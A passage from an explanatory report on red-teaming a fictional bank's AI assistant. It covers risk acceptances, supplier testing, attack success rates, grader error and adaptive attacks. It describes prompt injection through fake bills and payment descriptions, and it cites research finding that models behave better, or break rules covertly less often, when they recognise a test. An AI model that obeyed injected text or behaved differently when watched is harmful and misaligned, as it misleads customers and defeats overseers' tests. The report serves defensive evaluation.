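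The bank could remove the risk by blocking long messages again. But 150 customers a day would then have to telephone, and some would simply pay a fake bill that the assistant would have questioned. The head of retail banking therefore asks for a risk acceptance. The committee grants one until 4 March, on these conditions:

- The bank refunds anyone who pays a fake bill on the assistant's advice.
- The app withholds the assistant's reply to any letter that resembles the debt collector's layout.
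- The fraud department reports cases every week, and a third confirmed case ends the acceptance early.
- On 4 March the app stops accepting long messages unless the assistant has passed a retest or the committee has signed a new acceptance.

The refunds are needed because a bank can accept its own losses but has no right to accept a loss on a customer's behalf. The automatic cut-off makes doing nothing inconvenient for the owner, who would otherwise have little reason to finish the repair. Whoever signs must also have the power to switch the feature off. The system's owner was senior enough to sign for the rude reply in Polish, which was a low-severity fault.

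*Control 2.20* requires such a signature and a documented substitute control for every repair that misses its deadline. It also calls for storing test records where nobody can alter them, commonly for six years or more.

In January an internal auditor picks this finding from the list. She needs to read the attack log, both pages from the dispute, the committee's decision and the signed acceptance. The original rating must still be visible beside any later one. She has a tester rerun 20 of the bills while she watches, then checks the bank's payment records to see whether the promised refunds went out. Because the log contains working attacks, she reads it on the red team's system and doesn't take a copy.

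### Whether the red team should be able to block a release

Supporters of a veto argue that the owner, the developers and the marketing staff all have reasons to go ahead in the week before a launch. The interviews by Ren and colleagues include leaders who stopped an attack because it was succeeding. A red team with a veto can stop a launch without having to persuade such people. Supporters also argue that wrongly allowing a launch can do more harm than wrongly delaying one, because a bank can recover from launching two weeks late but cannot make customers' leaked balances private again.

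Red teaming began as part of deciding whether a project should go ahead, according to Majumdar and colleagues. This is a good argument for including testers in the meeting where the bank decides, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say.

Opponents reply that testers know the expected loss from a fault but not the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of costing the bank €400,000 before the next version removes it, an expected loss of €20,000. Delaying the launch by four weeks would cost €60,000 in extra call-centre work, so on those figures the bank should release.

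Giving the red team a veto could also make its testing worse. Owners might try to avoid a veto by describing less of the system, asking for a narrower scope or presenting a new product as a minor change. Testers who have already blocked several launches may hesitate to block another. If a system passes and later fails, its owner can say that the red team approved it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the public sector, leaves the decision to go ahead with senior owners and governance boards, who must base it on evidence.

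An automatic hold that only a senior body can lift would meet most of these concerns. If the assistant misses a pass mark that the bank set in advance, or has an open critical finding, the release stops without anyone needing the courage to stop it. The senior risk committee can lift the hold within two working days, but it must give its reasons in writing and name the person who accepts the risk. If the red team finds a danger that no pass mark covers, it can impose its own 48-hour hold, which gives the committee time to meet.

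The board should see how many holds the committee has lifted. The Financial Stability Board's list of information that boards receive already includes failures, the actions taken to limit them and audit reports. If the committee lifts nine holds out of ten, either the pass marks are too strict or the committee is ignoring them, and the board should find out which.

### Relying on a supplier's tests

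The most important part of the bank assistant belongs to another company, which has also tested it, but the bank is still responsible for it. Under the final guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued on 7 October 2026, a financial firm is accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that the guidelines cover every financial institution and every AI technology. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the expectations on oversight start in October 2027 and those on controls across a system's life start a year later.

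A supplier can do some tests much better than a bank. It can inspect the model's internals, run attacks on a scale no bank could afford, and hire chemists to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The supplier usually summarises the results in a model card or system card. The Financial Stability Board encourages firms to use these cards but warns that they are generally not written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a firm's own systems. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires an outside audit. It provides assurance about how the supplier governs its AI, but does not show that a particular model resists a particular attack.

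| Question about the bank assistant | What the supplier's tests can show | What the bank has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model obey instructions hidden in text? | How often it obeys the supplier's examples | Payment descriptions and pasted letters, with the bank's filters on |
| Will it help with serious crimes? | Most of the answer | A small sample in the languages customers use |
| Can one customer see another's balance? | Nothing, because the access rule belongs to the bank | Direct attacks on the access rule |
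| Can it order a card without the button? | Nothing | Direct attacks on the card service |
| Is a new version as safe as the old one? | Average results for each version | The bank's regression suite on both, plus new attacks |

FINOS points out that a firm that relies entirely on its supplier's evaluations also relies on the supplier to keep the model's behaviour consistent. The Financial Stability Board reports that some large international banks put supplied systems through the same checks as their own. They ask suppliers for standard disclosures, sometimes called "AI cards", and check the release notes of other software for AI features that vendors have added and nobody approved.

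Contracts often lag behind. Fintech News Singapore gives the example of a vendor that automatically updates an AI product without the customer's knowledge, under a contract that doesn't mention such updates. The invented bank's contract should cover at least the following:

- Permission to test. The supplier agrees to attacks from named accounts, including automated ones, and promises not to suspend those accounts or sue. According to Sinha and colleagues, leading providers' usage policies often give good-faith security researchers no protection.
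- Notice of changes. The bank hears 30 days before any change to the model, its hidden instructions or its built-in filters, and on the same day if the change is an emergency repair.
- Evidence. For each safety result, the supplier gives the model version, the date, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded.
- Incidents and faults. Each side tells the other within a day about an attack that affects the assistant. The contract also says who will warn other suppliers. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let researchers extract a model's training data. OpenAI repaired it after they reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.
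- Audit. The bank, or an auditor it shares with other customers, can check how the supplier ran its tests.

A small bank will struggle to get all this from a supplier with millions of customers. The Financial Stability Board suggests substitutes, including extra testing before deployment, starting with low-risk uses, stricter approval for certain actions, and warranties or indemnities. Of these, an indemnity protects customers least, because it only pays the bank after something has gone wrong.

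If the supplier refuses to tell the bank when it changes its hidden instructions, the bank can keep its daily test and the confirmation button, and the remaining risk may be tolerable. If the supplier refuses to let the bank attack the model at all, the bank should choose another model, or at least not give this one access to customers' accounts or a tool that can order cards.

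## How much a red-team result proves

A risk committee relies on the testers' reports when it holds a release or renews a risk acceptance. Some people who study red teaming think these reports are evidence a firm can base a decision on, while others think they mainly show that testing took place.

Much of this disagreement is about how often a test finds a fault that is really there. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a stranger can make the bank assistant show a false message. If the test would find such a fault 60% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to

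0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

A clean result that halves the risk from 30% to 15% is a good reason to change a decision, but it is far from proof of safety. If the test would find the fault only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the risk to 28%, and the bank has learned almost nothing, even though the two reports could look exactly alike.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a test that finds nothing. If somebody else can repeat the attack, the weakness exists, however poor the rest of the testing was. CSET likewise says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

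### What internal teams have reported

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of an internal team's work, reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. In one operation, testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, through which an attacker might have reached Microsoft's internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. In another, a model that handles images and text usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when they came in an image.

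The paper doesn't give the total number of findings or fixes. It describes five cases that the team chose, and reports a fix only for the video service. Microsoft's testers identify risks and leave the fixes to product teams, which may be why the paper rarely reports what happened after a finding.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before, but again doesn't total the findings. Its account of two image generators is more informative because it includes findings, a fix and the fix's drawback. Reviewers found that the first generator might depict children when a request only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. For the second generator, people reviewed more than 2,000 images and judged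 very few to be potentially harmful.

OpenAI has published some results from before and after repairs. The attack that imitates a model's private reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals exploit them. OpenAI also received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It says that "some" led to product fixes, some to changes in how it enforces its policies, and some to better-trained filters, but a reader can't tell how many, if any, led to no change.

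Even a complete count of harmful outputs would need context. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that the count may rise because a company has expanded its testing, not because its system has become more dangerous.

Microsoft and OpenAI choose what to publish about their own products, so these accounts probably favour successes. But they do show that testing has changed some systems, so it is unlikely to be only a formality.

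### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, which means visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises that companies or event organisers had described publicly, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude.

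They argue that when an exercise has a vague goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, nearly anything the testers do will count. Testers with little time then look for harms that are easy to produce. Crowdworkers, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, sometimes kept returning to one kind of risk, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of what the testers found, and developers often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to judge them. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

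Majumdar and colleagues build on this critique and on the Microsoft paper's warning about testing models apart from the systems around them. They argue that a failure can begin long before there is a model to attack, such as when a firm decides to use AI for a job that doesn't need it. Testers who only collect successful attacks on the finished product will miss that decision. The testers' findings are also of little use unless somebody ranks them, fixes the important faults and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without that process "merely a performative exercise". They expect a firm to know about every fault, but not to fix them all.

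Neither critique shows that red teaming fails to find faults. In every exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No developer cancelled a release, but this is weaker evidence against red teaming than it seems, because a developer who fixes a fault in time has no reason to cancel. Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument rather than new data, and acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI.

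The critics have a stronger case when they ask what happened after the test. The bank's finding about fake bills led to a changed app, a retest, a dispute and a risk acceptance with an end date, and an auditor can trace each of these. The minimum-effort testing that Ren and colleagues heard about could produce an equally polished report without leading to any further action.

### What an attack success rate measures

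*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors wouldn't compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, but red teams often make similarly mismatched comparisons without noticing.

An attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, so the testers have to define that probability. Chouldechova and colleagues' definition has three parts: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. The testers also have to say how they combine repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt on the bank assistant has an independent 1% chance of success. A report that counts single attempts will give 1%. A report that counts a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds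 will give

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Both figures are correct, but a manager who sees 1% for one supplier's model and 39% for another's might choose between them for no good reason.

Averages can also hide differences between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model repeatedly at different temperatures. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts came to vary much more. A bank that reported only the average could miss a change that matters to an attacker with time to retry.

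A comparison of red-team results can be called coherent if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and valid if the tests measure them accurately. More attempts narrow the margin of error from chance, including the one given by the rule of three, but don't correct a badly chosen definition or a biased grader.

### Different testers find different faults

In the contest replica described earlier, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. A report based only on the human attacks would have made the same model look far safer.

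A red team's results depend on its members' backgrounds as well as their skill. Feffer and colleagues found that subject experts and crowdworkers chose different risks, and that the experts explored theirs more deeply. In two of the exercises they studied, testing continued for six or seven months before release. Microsoft said in July 2026 that meaningful testing of advanced systems needs people from outside corporate security teams, because misuse varies with language and place. It is funding new safety assessments on six continents.

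A bank can estimate how much its testers miss by having two of them work separately at first. Suppose one finds 12 faults in the assistant, the other finds ten, and four appear on both lists. The second tester found a third of the first tester's faults. If she was equally likely to find any fault, her ten are about a third of the total, which is therefore

12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Two testers found 18 faults between them, and the overlap in their findings suggests that about 12 more remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For faults, the estimate will usually be too low, because both testers tend to find the easy ones. Even so, an estimate of 12 undiscovered faults gives the committee more information than a statement that the testing was thorough.

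### Graders make mistakes

AI judges are often bad at deciding whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with people's verdicts on 6,442 samples. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and they substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded.

Developers usually check a judge against a fixed set of answers, where it tends to agree closely with people. Attacks produce unfamiliar kinds of answers, so the judge's accuracy on the old set no longer applies. Changing the judge can also change the result. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions.

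Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges were adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Deciding whether investment advice suits a particular customer is probably closer to the medical case.

A good repair can look useless if the judge's error rate changes. Suppose testers send 1,000 fake letters to the bank assistant before a repair and 1,000 after it. The repair reduces successful attacks from 50 to 10. But it also makes the assistant quote the suspicious phone number when warning the customer, and the judge sometimes counts these warnings as successful attacks.

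| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 10 |
| Real successes the judge detects (90%) | 45 | 9 |
| Harmless replies the judge wrongly flags | 9.5 (1% of 950) | 49.5 (5% of 990) |
| Total the judge reports | About 55 | About 59 |

The bank would conclude that the repair had made things slightly worse, although it had prevented four successes in five.

A person could catch this by reading 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies from each version without knowing which version wrote them. The bank's results for card orders avoid the problem because they come from the card service's log and don't need a judge.

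### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The Gemma results showed how far stored attacks can understate the risk from new ones, and published tests of defences have the same weakness. The 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

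Several of OpenAI's fixed tests are now too easy to be informative, because its latest model resists more than 97% of the attacks in them. Against GPT-Red, an attacker that adapts, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of direct attacks. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The company measured the rate in new scenarios, which makes simple memorisation less likely, but the figure is still weaker evidence of how well the model would resist attackers who use different methods.

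No amount of testing will remove this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. They conclude that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A red team should therefore report how much effort its attacks took. A bank can better estimate a thief's likely costs from "Two testers needed nine days to get a false message through" than from a percentage.

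The team should also show that its attacks could have worked. CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of a system beside the guarded one. In the exercise on pasted letters, the final 600 letters all failed after the bank extended its filter. The tester could run the same 600 with the filter off. If 70 then succeed, the filter stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked, but if none succeed, the letters were too weak to test it.

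### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better during a test than in use if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Across pairs of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability of being a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools, the kind of system of most concern to a bank.

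A test is less reliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being evaluated. That research concerned a model's own misconduct. It is less clear whether recognising a test also makes a model better at resisting a stranger's instructions in a payment description.

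Tests can mislead even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Choong and colleagues observe that AI systems often do worse in real use than in research conditions, and they think unrealistic scenarios and overly clean data are part of the reason. A failed attack on a copy of a system is harder to interpret than a successful one, which may well work on the live system too, as all three of GPT-Red's attacks on the vending machine did.

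The bank can make its 50 invented customers more convincing, with ordinary names, irregular spending and a few misspelt messages. It can then run the same 200 attacks on these accounts and on obviously artificial ones. If 15 attacks succeed on the realistic accounts and four on the artificial ones, the bank's earlier results were probably too favourable. Similar counts would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have recognised both sets as tests.

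### The occasions on which each weakness matters most

All four weaknesses can affect any test. The table gives the one that probably does most damage on each occasion.

| Occasion | Main weakness | Reason | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test recognition | The assistant has no real customers yet, so nearly all the evidence comes from a copy | Realistic accounts, then a small pilot |
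| After a material change | Grader error | The decision depends on comparing two versions, and the judge may make different mistakes on each | A person reads replies from both without knowing which is which |
| At set intervals | Fixed tests | Stored attacks get older between reviews, while criminals learn | Days set aside for new attacks |
| On demand | Tester variation | One person has a few days and a news report that suggests where to look | A colleague writes ten attacks before seeing the tester's |

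Tester variation comes a close second before release, when the bank has no complaints or logs to show its testers what they have overlooked.

### Whether red teaming reduces incidents

The strongest evidence for red teaming would be a finding that firms that do more of it have fewer incidents. Neither the accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI nor the critiques by Feffer, Majumdar and their colleagues include that comparison. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the published case for red teaming is based mostly on the faults that testers find, rather than on evidence that it protected customers from harm.

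Simply comparing firms' recorded incidents would not show whether red teaming reduces them, because a firm that tests more also tends to notice more. If a careful bank has 10 incidents in a year and detects 8, while a careless one has 20 and detects 6, the careless bank looks safer. Firms with the riskiest systems may also test the most, which would make red teaming look harmful.

A useful dataset would record the following for each system:

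- its risk tier, its tools and the number of conversations each month
- tester-days spent on each of the four occasions, and who did the testing
- each finding, its severity, and the dates on which someone found it, repaired it and retested it
- incidents and near misses, which outside reviewers identify by reading a random sample of conversations, so that every firm's figures depend on the same search

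Supervisors could then assign extra testing at random. Every high-risk system would get the usual minimum, and half would get an additional outside exercise each year. If a system normally has one serious incident every five years and the extra testing halves that rate, the study would need about 235 system-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty banks with 12 high-risk systems each could supply that in two years, while a single bank would need almost 40 years.

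One bank can still learn something from its own logs by replaying the attacks criminals sent last quarter on an isolated copy of the assistant from before the red team's repairs. If 11 of 40 succeed on the old version and none on the current one, the repairs probably prevented some harm. The number of incidents avoided might be lower than 11, because another control could have stopped some of the attacks, or higher, because criminals who had found a working method would have used it again.

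### Wording that a red team can defend

A defensible report states what the testers attacked, how hard they tried, what happened and what they left out. The figures below are invented.

| Claims too much | Defensible |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is safe from prompt injection." | "Two testers spent 15 days attacking the May configuration through payment descriptions and pasted letters. They found three ways to show a false message. The developers repaired all three, and our retests of the repairs failed to break them. We did not test help articles." |
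| "The attack success rate is 2%." | "The assistant recommended paying 12 of 600 fake bills. Nine of the 12 used one layout, which worked in nine of 20 attempts. A person checked every reply." |
| "The filter works." | "With the filter on, none of 600 letters produced a false phone number. With it off, 70 of the same letters did. Most were variations on a few originals, so an attacker with a new idea may do better." |
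| "The new model is safer than the old one." | "Of 300 stored attacks, four worked on the new model and 11 on the old. Two days of new attacks on the new model produced two more successes. We did not write new attacks for the old one." |
| "We found fewer faults this year, so the risk is falling." | "We found nine faults in 60 tester-days, compared with 14 in 90 last year. The rate is almost unchanged." |
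| "Red teaming prevented 11 incidents." | "Eleven of the 40 attacks that criminals sent last quarter worked on a copy of the assistant without our repairs. None worked on the current version. We do not know how many would have harmed a customer." |
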